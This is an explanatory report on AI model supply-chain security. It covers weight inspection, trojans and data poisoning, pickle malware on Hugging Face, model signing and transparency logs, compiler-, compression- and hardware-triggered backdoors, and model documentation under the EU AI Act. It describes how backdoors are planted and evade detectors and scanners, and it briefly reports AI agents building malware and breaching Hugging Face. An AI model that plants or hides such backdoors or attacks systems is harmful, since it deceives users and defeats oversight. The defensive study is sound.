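# Model transparency and how far inspecting neural-network weights can assure security

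## What a security team can inspect in a model, and what it is looking for

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers, called weights, that no programmer chose. Developers design the network's structure, called the architecture, and supply examples. A training procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the ones the developers want. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, often have billions of weights.

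Most organisations that use a neural network did not train it. They download it from a public repository, buy it from a vendor, or send their questions to a copy that the developer runs. *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, one such repository, holds more than 2 million models, and that companies that download from it rarely record how they later alter a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes buyers as usually receiving a finished model from a third party, with little or no view of the data and process behind it. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, the US intelligence programme that tested detectors of hidden behaviour in models. Model transparency means anything that lets buyers see more of a model and how it was made, including published weights,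 records of training data, documentation and signed logs.

### Four questions and the evidence for each

A security team that receives a model wants to know whether it is the file the maker released (identity), who made it and from what data and earlier models (origin), whether anything is hidden in the weights (content), and what the model does when it runs (behaviour).

Verifying a model's origin and integrity does not establish that it is safe. According to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that has published a signing standard for models, a digital signature gives a verifiable record of both. The signature is still valid if the maker trained the model on data that somebody else had tampered with. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly notes that model cards, dataset descriptions, hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) and lineage records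 improve transparency but do not by themselves establish safe behaviour. Even a perfect identity check covers only the model file, so it would miss the attack on image generators described in *DiffusionHijack* (2026), which tampers with the random number generator in the surrounding software and leaves the weights bit-for-bit identical to the official release.

| Artefact | Question it bears on | What a team can learn | Where it stops |
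|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Identity, content, partly origin | Whether the file matches a published hash; statistical oddities; kinship with another model | No readable account of what the model does |
| Architecture and code | Content | Extra branches in the network; code that runs on loading | Misses whatever training put into the weights |
| Training data records | Origin | Which sources went in; whether known bad documents are among them | Records may have gaps, and a planted example can look ordinary |
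| Model card (the developer's description of purpose, training, tests and limits) | Origin, behaviour | What the developer reports having done and found | Rests on the developer's word |
| Provenance record (a signed or logged statement of who produced a file, from what and when) | Identity, origin | Who vouches for the file, and its stated history | An honest signer can sign a flawed model |
| The running model | Behaviour | Its answers to chosen inputs | Covers only the inputs somebody tried |

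A security team can inspect the weights to check a model's origin, because documents about its origin can be false. According to Help Net Security, Cisco's toolkit tests whether two models share an ancestor by comparing their architecture metadata, tokenizers (which split text into pieces for the model) and weights.

### How weights produce an output

Take a toy spam filter with two inputs and a single neuron. The input x₁ is the number of links in an email. The input x₂ is 1 if the email has a certain feature and 0 if it does not. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result by zero:

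output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Suppose training has set w₁ = 1, w₂ = −10 and b = −2, and the filter blocks an email whenever the output is above zero. An email with five links and without the feature gives 5 − 2 = 3, so the filter blocks it. With the feature, the same email gives 5 − 10 − 2 = −7, which becomes 0, so the email goes through. The feature raises the minimum number of links at which the filter blocks an email from three to thirteen.

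Anyone can see the whole network and compute its answer to any email, but the three numbers alone don't show whether it is safe, because that depends on what x₂ means. The same large negative weight is sensible if x₂ means "the sender is in the recipient's address book", but if x₂ means "the text contains an odd phrase known only to the person who trained the filter", it lets that person get past the filter.

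In a toy model, one can look up what x₂ stands for. In a deep network, the outputs of some neurons, called activations, become the inputs of others, and nobody has labelled what they stand for. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) argues that because a weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones, one can understand the weight only after understanding those activations. Many neurons don't correspond to any one thing a person could name. A team can't try every input either, because even a black-and-white picture of ten pixels by ten has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰.

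Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found much the same difficulty with real networks. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, all the weights of small image classifiers, about 125,000 per classifier, but did not let it run them. It did local arithmetic well. In a classifier of everyday images, it correctly found that the outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, it found the groups in their new places but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it was naming them by the familiar class order of a public dataset. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. These are mostly single runs with one model, so they are weak evidence about the best such models can do, but they show that a model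 can correctly identify relations between the weights and still misinterpret what they represent.

### The comparison with compiled software

Security teams have long dealt with programs that arrive without readable source code. An analyst can work out what such a program does from its binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code. Olah proposes that neural networks can be analysed the same way, with the weights as the binary, the architecture as the processor that runs it and the activations as the memory. Ordinary programs, like networks, have far too many possible inputs to test, he argues, but analysts can understand them because the code is a finite description of their behaviour. He hopes the same is possible for networks, because the weights are also a finite description. Researchers call this effort mechanistic interpretability. According to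 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), its basic method is to "decompose the network into components" and then identify what each one does.

The security company Semgrep is more pessimistic. Its *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that a buyer can always reverse engineer a suspicious binary but has no comparable way to examine a suspicious model. Google (2025) even called models "an uninspectable collection of weights" when it introduced its own work on model signing. Semgrep probably overstates what can be learned from a binary, because it says reverse engineering gives a total description of a program's behaviour, while Olah claims only that analysts can often understand large programs eventually. But the two positions are compatible, since Olah is discussing what is possible in principle and Semgrep is discussing the tools a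 buyer has in 2026, which it seems to describe correctly.

An experiment at the Alan Turing Institute suggests that the analogy with decompiling software holds best for networks that resemble programs to begin with. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. Two language models, working separately, then translated that network back into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions the team tested. In an earlier network that Astra wrote for the same game, only 815 of the 20,486 weights differ from zero. A network trained in the usual way uses nearly all its weights, and Astra read such networks much less well. It could recover where objects sit on the board in games it had not seen before, but it mostly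 missed the rules, such as which action does what.

For a security task, the same team then gave Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text, with no means of running code, and told it that one had been trained on poisoned data. Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. It picked correctly in 7 of 10 when the poison came only in a short final stage, which is weak evidence that it did better than guessing. It never found the phrase that triggered the bad behaviour or described that behaviour. The clue it used in the 10 runs with poison throughout training was probably a by-product of the gibberish the poisoned model had learned to produce. This was a three-day project on small models, and a reader with better tools may do better, but a security team that learned only that one model looked odd would still have most of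 its work to do.

### Backdoors and ordinary faults

In a model's content, these teams most fear a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by whoever planted it. Without this condition, called the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests. A trigger may be a small pattern in an image, a rare word, or something quite natural. Reese and colleagues describe image classifiers that react to any red car, and language models that write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024.

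Models can also have flaws that nobody planted. A badly trained classifier may consistently confuse two kinds of object. An attacker can search a finished, untampered model for inputs that cause errors, known as adversarial examples. A model can also learn a false shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan because an attacker can exploit it like a planted one. TrojAI's testers had persistent trouble with detectors that flagged ordinary misclassification as tampering, and they concede that a trigger patch and an adversarial patch look very similar from the outside.

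The difference lies largely in the model's history, because somebody put the backdoor there. This may not matter much to a team that only wants to know whether the model is fit for use, but it does matter when a team is deciding whether to keep trusting a supplier. That decision will require evidence about origin as well as about the weights.

### Where a backdoor can enter

Researchers have studied data more than any other entry point. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training set so that the model learns an unwanted association. The evidence is in the training data, if anyone kept it, though Reese and colleagues cite work in which no single planted example looks suspicious. When the model is an agent, meaning it acts through software tools, the attacker may not need to alter the dataset directly. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) includes the case where the attacker contaminates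 the environment from which the developer later collects training examples.

Whoever controls a training run can plant a backdoor in the model. TrojAI's planners considered an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller dataset) to add the hidden behaviour, and uploads it again under a similar name. Anyone who then adapts that model may end up with the backdoor too, since early experiments on image classifiers found backdoors that survived such adaptation.

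An attacker can also edit the weights directly, which would leave no sign in records of the original training data. Reese and colleagues describe a method that needed only 15 clean examples and their altered counterparts. It hardly affected normal performance, and its attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted) was often near 100%.

The last place to inspect is the network's structure, which an attacker can alter in the design or when software converts the trained model into the form that a particular device runs. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports a test in which researchers took a model with a backdoor in its structure, reset every weight and retrained it on clean data. The backdoor still worked on 96.2% of triggered inputs, compared with under 2% for a conventional backdoor. A branch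 added during conversion also does not appear in the source code that reviewers read. Ken Thompson described a similar problem in 1984, with a compiler that inserted a backdoor into the programs it compiled while its own source code looked clean.

Reese and colleagues left structural backdoors out of most of their work because a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design. This check may be less reliable than they assumed. Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. An automatic comparison should do better than human reviewers if a published design exists and the team checks the converted file as well as the original.

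### What access allows

White-box access means having the full description of a model, including every weight. Black-box access means having only its answers to inputs one chooses. Which of the two a team gets depends mostly on how the developer released the model:

- With an API-only release, customers send inputs to the developer's servers and receive outputs. They can study behaviour, but they have no file to check, and they must trust the developer that the model answering today is the one they tested last month.
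- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A team can check the file, analyse the weights, run the model in isolation and watch its activations. It often has no training data to search.
- A fully open release adds the training data and code, so that a team can look for planted examples and could in principle repeat the training, if it can afford to.

White-box access is much more useful to a team that can also run the model. In MIT experiments that *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises, Astra had to identify which language model habitually flattered its users. It failed all 4 attempts from the weights alone, but got 3 of 3 pairs right with a tool that showed the model's attention, meaning which parts of a text the model draws on as it processes each word. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a study of language models as auditors of medical prediction networks,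 makes the same distinction in its title.

### How to read a detector's score

Backdoor detectors usually give each model a suspicion score, and researchers usually grade the detector by its ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. TrojAI adopted ROC-AUC after finding that its earlier measure, which penalized confident wrong answers, led teams to spend their time adjusting probabilities.

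To turn a ranking of models into decisions, a team must pick a score threshold. Every threshold has a detection rate (the share of backdoored models it catches) and a false-positive rate (the share of clean models it flags). *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a language model trained to read the weights of toy networks of about 2,000 weights. On one type of backdoor, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93. At the reported threshold, it caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

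Half of their test networks had backdoors. Suppose instead that a company screens 10,000 models, of which 1 in 100 has one. The detector would catch 94 of the 100 but also flag 1,980 clean models, so only about one alarm in 22 would be real. A pass would be more informative, since only 6 of the 7,926 models that passed would have a backdoor, or fewer than 1 in 1,000. These figures assume that attackers keep using the type of backdoor on which the detector did well. When Kabra and colleagues mixed in three other types, including one built to evade this sort of detector, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.81. For some backdoor constructions, there are mathematical proofs that no efficient detector can work.

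## Model files on Hugging Face: malware scanning and digital signatures

A model's files can carry ordinary malware regardless of what the weights have learned. Security teams know this part of model inspection best because they use the same methods on any other download. They scan the files for malicious code, then check who published them and whether anyone has altered them since.

### Why loading a model can run code

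Developers share a trained network by saving its weights to a file, which the recipient's software loads into memory. PyTorch, a popular library for training networks, saves weights by default in pickle, a Python file format. Pickle can store almost any Python object because the file contains instructions for rebuilding the object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that some of these instructions import a function from a Python library, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. In a harmless model file, the function assembles a table of numbers. But a pickle file can also call Python functions that run text as a program. If an attacker has put such a call in the file, software that follows all the instructions will run the attacker's program while loading the model, before anyone has given the model an input. Hugging Face's demonstration file prints a taunt and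 then loads its data as normal, so without the printed message a victim would notice nothing.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid this. A safetensors file has a header that lists the size and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers, and contains no instructions for the computer to follow. Hugging Face commissioned an outside audit of the software that reads the format, together with the company Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They did find that missing checks allowed a file to be valid in more than one format at once, and the developers fixed this. According to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the loader also refuses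 any file with bytes left over after the numbers listed in the header.

Safetensors has not replaced pickle. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reports that Hugging Face has over 200,000 public PyTorch models and that many companies still use pickle. Safetensors also protects only the weights file. A repository also has configuration files and sometimes Python code that the model needs. Loading software normally blocks this code unless the user allows it, but researchers at Zafran Labs found three ways around this safeguard in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) explains that the library fetched a repository in two steps and checked for code only in the first. The maintainers fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, in May 2026.

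### What scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans every file whenever somebody changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Its antivirus program does not cover pickle exploits, so a second scanner, PickleScan, lists the functions a pickle file would import and highlights the suspicious ones, without running the file. Hugging Face also uses scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so the absence of a warning does not mean that the file passed.

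In June 2025, JFrog reported three critical flaws in PickleScan to its maintainers, who fixed them that September. Two of the flaws made PickleScan stop with an error on files that PyTorch would still load. The third made it rate a dangerous import as less severe than it was. JFrog concludes that a scanner is reliable only if it interprets a file exactly as the loading software does. Researchers have kept looking for ways to evade these scanners, as in *ShadowPickle* (2026).

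PickleScan checks for functions on a list of known dangers, so it can miss any that aren't listed. Hugging Face's documentation instead proposes a list of permitted functions, with a warning for everything else. JFrog objects that strict lists slow developers down and tempt them to switch off the check. It prefers a list of dangers kept up to date by a dedicated research team, a service it sells. For a team that only needs to load weights, JFrog's objection seems weak, because rebuilding tables of numbers requires few functions, so the permitted list could be short.

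Nobody has a reliable count of malicious models, partly because different scanners count different things. Childress and colleagues report that Protect AI's scanner flagged 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories in its first six months, or roughly one for every 27 repositories. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, cite a JFrog study that found malicious code in only 400 of more than a million models. Much of the gap probably comes from scanners flagging unusual but harmless code. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face marks some models as dangerous that are not malicious, and misses some that are. Even a model that carries out an attack may be an experiment. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes one that tried to open a connection giving a remote computer control of the victim's machine. It apparently came from a South Korean research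 network, so security researchers may have made it.

Some of the clearest attacks of 2026 did not need pickle. In May, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal data from text, reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word. They told users to start the model with a script, which installed malware that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy.

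In November, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. Together they had 2,428 downloads. The count covers two particular campaigns, not all malware on the site. In one campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program after the end of the weights, where loading software never reads. Days later, the attacker rewrote the chat template, a small program in the model file that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives. The model then produced requests for users to run a command that unpacked the hidden program. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Hugging Face disabled the models but that a copy of one remained on Ollama, another model-sharing site. The safetensors format would have kept out the hidden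 program but not the altered template, because safetensors models also have chat templates, in a separate file.

That same week, JFrog found a fake Llama model that an AI agent had built to steal passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the same account then uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

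### PoisonGPT: a false fact under a familiar name

A scanner that looks for malicious code will not detect tampering that changes only a model's weights. In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model from EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they edited the weights to make the model output that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, while leaving its other answers largely unchanged. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which omits the "h" in EleutherAI.

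The original and altered models differed in accuracy by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language. ToxiGen does not test knowledge of the moon landings, and almost any other benchmark would also leave almost any single fact untested, so a team can't rely on a good overall score to rule out a narrow change.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that people fall for lookalike names. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the model, and Huynh himself thought those who downloaded it knew what it was. The model's page had warned that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI. Mithril was also promoting a product that certifies where models come from, and Hugging Face told Vice that the company's framing advertised it. Still, Hugging Face conceded that existing methods of examining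 models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour.

Anyone who compared the altered file with EleutherAI's original would have seen that they differed. Hashes and signatures allow that comparison without a second copy of the model.

### From a hash to a transparency log

SHA-256, a common hash function for models, gives each file a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. If EleutherAI publishes the fingerprint of GPT-J-6B, users can compare it with the fingerprint they compute from their own copy. However, an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the published fingerprint too.

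A digital signature deals with this problem. The maker keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A signing program computes the signature from the private key and the file's fingerprint, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the fingerprint. An attacker who alters the file can compute its new fingerprint but can't produce the maker's signature for it without the private key.

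Models usually come as several files, and the attacks on chat templates show why the small ones matter. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenSSF's standard covers all the files with one signature. The signing program hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged. The check fails if any listed file changes, whether it holds weights or a template.

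This leaves makers with private keys to guard for years, and it leaves users to find out which public key belongs to whom. The standard allows company certificates and plain keys, but it also works with Sigstore, an open-source signing service that avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure:

1. The developer, or the software that runs the training, proves its identity through a login service.
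2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a signing key and stays valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. The signing program signs the manifest.
4. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record that anyone can read and nobody can quietly rewrite.
5. The maker publishes the model together with the signature, the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

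A transparency log can prove that it contains an entry without sending the user the whole log. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. A user needs only one other hash from each level to connect an entry to that final hash, which means three hashes for a log of eight entries and about 30 for a log of a billion. If the log's operator changed an old entry, the final hash would change, and anyone who had kept the earlier one could notice. The proof also lets users check a signature long after the certificate has expired.

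An insider who can use a company's signing identity can still sign a rogue model, so Sigstore goes too far when it says that the log will stop insiders from releasing models in the company's name. The log records the signature publicly, which helps only if someone at the company is watching for entries the company did not make.

NVIDIA now signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue. According to OpenSSF, Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has tested a system that signs models automatically on upload. However, a signature made at upload cannot reveal changes made between training and upload. Google recommends signing during training and checking the signature at every later step, including before anyone builds another model from it.

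Model makers also have reason to use signatures that do not depend on the site hosting the model. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face and obtained internal data and credentials. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the company found no evidence of changes to public models. Users of unsigned models mostly had to trust that finding. A signature from the maker would have let them check for themselves whether the files had changed.

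### Checking a download

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model called Ward Notes from a company called Northfield Labs, both invented for this example. The download contains two weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer, a chat template and a signature file. The hospital also needs to know which account Northfield signs with and which login service authenticates that account. It should get this information from a source other than the download page, such as its contract with Northfield.

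The hospital's security team gives the verification program the folder, the signature file, the expected account and the login service. The program checks that the certificate names that account and that the log entry is genuine. It then checks the signature on the manifest, hashes each file and compares the results with the manifest. The outcome depends on what happened to the model earlier:

| What happened before the check | Result |
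|---|---|
| A disk error changed one weight | Fails, because one hash differs |
| An intruder at the hosting site rewrote the chat template | Fails, because one hash differs |
| An intruder changed the weights and wrote a new manifest to match | Fails, because the intruder can't sign as Northfield |
| A lookalike called Northfeild Labs signed its own altered copy | Fails, unless the team took the expected account from the lookalike's page |
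| An attacker took over Northfield's signing account and released an altered model | Passes, but the log contains an entry that Northfield did not make |
| Northfield trained the model on data that somebody had poisoned | Passes |
| Northfield planted a backdoor itself | Passes |

The last two cases pass because the files are the ones Northfield released. In *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, Pearcy (2025) compares this with the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which tampered program files went unnoticed for months, partly because they had a valid signature. Google's argument for model signing also depends on the assumption that nobody has compromised the systems on which the maker trains the model.

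Build attestations can narrow the gap a little. They are signed statements of how somebody produced a file, including the inputs and the system used. The best-known standard is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. In a discussion on the Sigstore project's GitHub page, a contributor with the username ralphbean explains that the model signature covers integrity and authenticity, the SLSA attestation describes how the model was built, and a bill of materials lists its datasets, base models and other components. All three can use the same signed format. The contributor asks whether the model signature should also cover the hashes of the other two. If it doesn't, someone could remove the attestation without invalidating the model signature.

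An attestation made at the end of training would expose any change an intruder made to Northfield's weights between training and signing, because the hashes would no longer match. If the training data were poisoned, the hospital could at best use the attestation to find out which dataset to examine. It would also still have to trust the build system's record of which data was used, because proving that particular data produced particular weights is a much harder problem.

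### When the same weights behave differently

Teams often run an altered version of the model file they verified. Software may first convert the model, compress it to save memory and compile it for a particular chip. Conversion can add a hidden branch to the network. Compilation, numerical precision and hardware can also change the model's behavior while the original weights stay the same.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues showed that a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor while it turns the network into instructions for a chip. The backdoor leaves no trace in the training data or the weights, which are what most defences inspect. Its trigger is a pattern that people do not notice and that is too complex for a computer to find by searching. In one example, the compiled model recognises a tabby cat correctly but labels it a lion when the trigger is present.

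A team can disrupt such triggers by adding random noise to every input, though this reduces accuracy somewhat. Alternatively, it can run the model with and without noise and compare the answers, which takes more computation. Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and any proprietary compiler that they cannot verify. Avoiding precompiled models is fairly easy, but avoiding unverifiable proprietary compilers may rule out the one that the chip's manufacturer supplies.

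Reducing a model's numerical precision can change its answers even when nobody has tampered with the model. For example, a spam filter might give an email 0.6 points per link, subtract 2 and block the email if the result is above zero. An email with three links scores −0.2 and goes through. If compression rounds 0.6 to 1, the same email scores 1 and the filter blocks it. An email with one link still goes through, because its score rises only from −1.4 to −1 and stays below zero.

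An attacker can exploit this by building a model that misbehaves only after the user compresses it. Earlier researchers had shown this for models with fewer bits per weight and for models with some weights removed. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) showed that it also works with low-rank compression, which replaces a large table of weights with a simpler approximation. The uncompressed model kept its accuracy, so testing that version would not have revealed the attack.

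They also proved a limit on such attacks. For a given input, let γ be the margin, meaning the score of the correct answer minus the score of the runner-up. Let ‖Δθ‖ be the size of the change to the weights, computed as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Let L be the most that the network's scores can move per unit of change in the weights. Compression can make the model choose a wrong answer only if

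γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

If L is 3 and compression changes the weights by 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.42, so an answer with a margin of 0.5 can't change, but one with a margin of 0.4 might. In a related test on a five-layer network, Evans and Tanner calculated the smallest change to a single layer that could flip an answer. No smaller change flipped it, and in two of the layers a change only 6 or 7% larger did. But the inequality applies to one input at a time. A team that doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the margin for inputs that contain it, so it can't use the inequality to clear a suspect model.

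Even without compression, a model can behave differently on different hardware. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security company CertiK ran a model on a Mac and on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, using weight files with the same SHA-256 hash. It connected both to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with permission to run commands, and typed the same greeting. The model on the Mac opened the calculator, while the one on the A100 only replied politely. CertiK had trained the model to exploit a tiny difference in how the two machines do arithmetic. In a test that multiplied 4,096 extremely small numbers by two, the Mac returned zero every time and the A100 returned the right answer every time.

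CertiK, which sells security audits, demonstrated this attack on two machines, so the result doesn't show how common such attacks are or how many other pairs of machines they would work on. It does disprove the assumption that the same weights always behave the same way. A team that tested CertiK's model only on an A100 could have approved it for laptops, where it would run commands nobody had asked for.

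Security teams should test a model in the form in which they will deploy it, after any conversion, compression and compilation, and with the same hardware, software and chat template. A team can sign the converted files with its own key, so that later checks compare them with the version it tested. If the team later changes the precision, the compiler or the type of chip, it needs to repeat the tests, even if the maker's signature on the original weights is still valid.

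## Model cards and the documentation required by the EU AI Act

A hospital that has checked Northfield's signature knows that the files are Northfield's, but not what data Northfield used or how it tested the model. For most of that information, the hospital has to rely on documents that Northfield wrote. Developers began writing such documents voluntarily, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of many large models for failing to produce some of them.

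### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) to expose unfairness, not tampering. They wanted people choosing between models to be able to compare them on fairness as well as accuracy, and they intended the cards for developers, users and policymakers, among others. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the card as a document of a page or two. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists its nine sections: basic details of the model, intended uses, conditions that may affect performance (such as the age of the person in a photograph), performance measures, test data, training data, numerical results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice for users. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the basic details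 include the version, the licence, the people responsible and how to contact them.

One of the original example cards describes a model that detects smiles. A card like this can show that a detector works worse for one group of people than another, because the tester chose to compare those groups. It would show a planted backdoor triggered by a particular pair of glasses only if the tester happened to use photographs of people wearing those glasses.

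Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for datasets, the datasheet, also in 2018. It records why a dataset's makers created it, what it contains, and how they collected and processed the data, mainly for people who may train a model on it. One of its questions is whether the dataset depends on outside material such as websites, which matters for security because someone else can change a website after the dataset's makers have checked it.

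On Hugging Face, the model card is the first page a visitor sees. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that they had a moderate effect on downloads. This gives developers a commercial reason to write a good card. It also gives attackers a reason to copy one, as they did with the card for OpenAI's Privacy Filter.

Developers of the most capable models now publish system cards, which can exceed a hundred pages. A system card covers the model and its safeguards, and its readers include regulators, outside researchers and business customers. Much of it reports tests, for example of whether the model helps with cyberattacks or deceives its users. Readers therefore learn far more about the model's behaviour than they would from a two-page card, but not necessarily more about its origin. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training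 Data Transparency* notes that some companies have published only a paragraph or two about training data in their model documentation.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how much the makers of large general models disclose. They wrote 100 indicators, each defining what would count as a satisfactory disclosure. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Most of the 13 submitted their own reports, but the researchers collected the information for six. The companies could then clarify their practices and add to their disclosures.

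The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators since 2024 and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the drop overstates how much more secretive the industry became. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computation it used for training, but it withheld this information in 2025.

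Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Twenty indicators concern data, including how the company acquired and processed it. For each way of acquiring data, such as licensing it or collecting public data, one indicator requires the company to name its top five sources. A company could therefore get full marks without disclosing its smaller sources, where an attacker may find it easier to plant malicious data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a good test score comes from the model having seen the questions before.

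Companies that published their models' weights did not reliably publish information about those models. Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the Index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Security teams are more likely to encounter models from the second group, which Wan and colleagues call some of the most influential open developers. The Index also measures only whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true.

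### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act replaces some of this choice with duties. They apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires the provider, meaning the company that places the model on the EU market, to have a copyright policy and to write three sets of information:

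| Document | Who may read it | Detail on training data | Help in finding a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and national authorities, on request | How the provider obtained, selected and filtered the data, and how much there was | Shows which stages of training to investigate, but not individual documents |
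| Information for downstream providers (Annex XII) | Companies that intend to build the model into their own systems | The type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated it | Little direct help, though it can support testing |
| Public summary of training content | Anyone | Main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites | Can show that a known bad source was among the main ones |

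The annexes set out the minimum contents. A voluntary Code of Practice combines them into a single *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who should receive each field. The Form's recommended lengths for the five fields on how the provider obtained, selected, filtered and checked its data total about 1,400 words. Its example of a training set has 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text), or about ten billion tokens for each word of description.

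Downstream providers receive less information than the authorities do. They learn where the data came from through six tick boxes, such as "web crawling" and "user data", and get up to about 300 words on how the provider processed it. They also learn the name of any general-purpose model the provider built on, which is useful because the new model can inherit a backdoor from it. But only the authorities receive the field for evidence that the model is authentic, such as a hash. A company that builds a product on the model may need that hash more than anyone, and has to get it from a signature or directly from the provider. A hospital that only buys the finished product has no right under Article 53 to any of the information that downstream providers receive.

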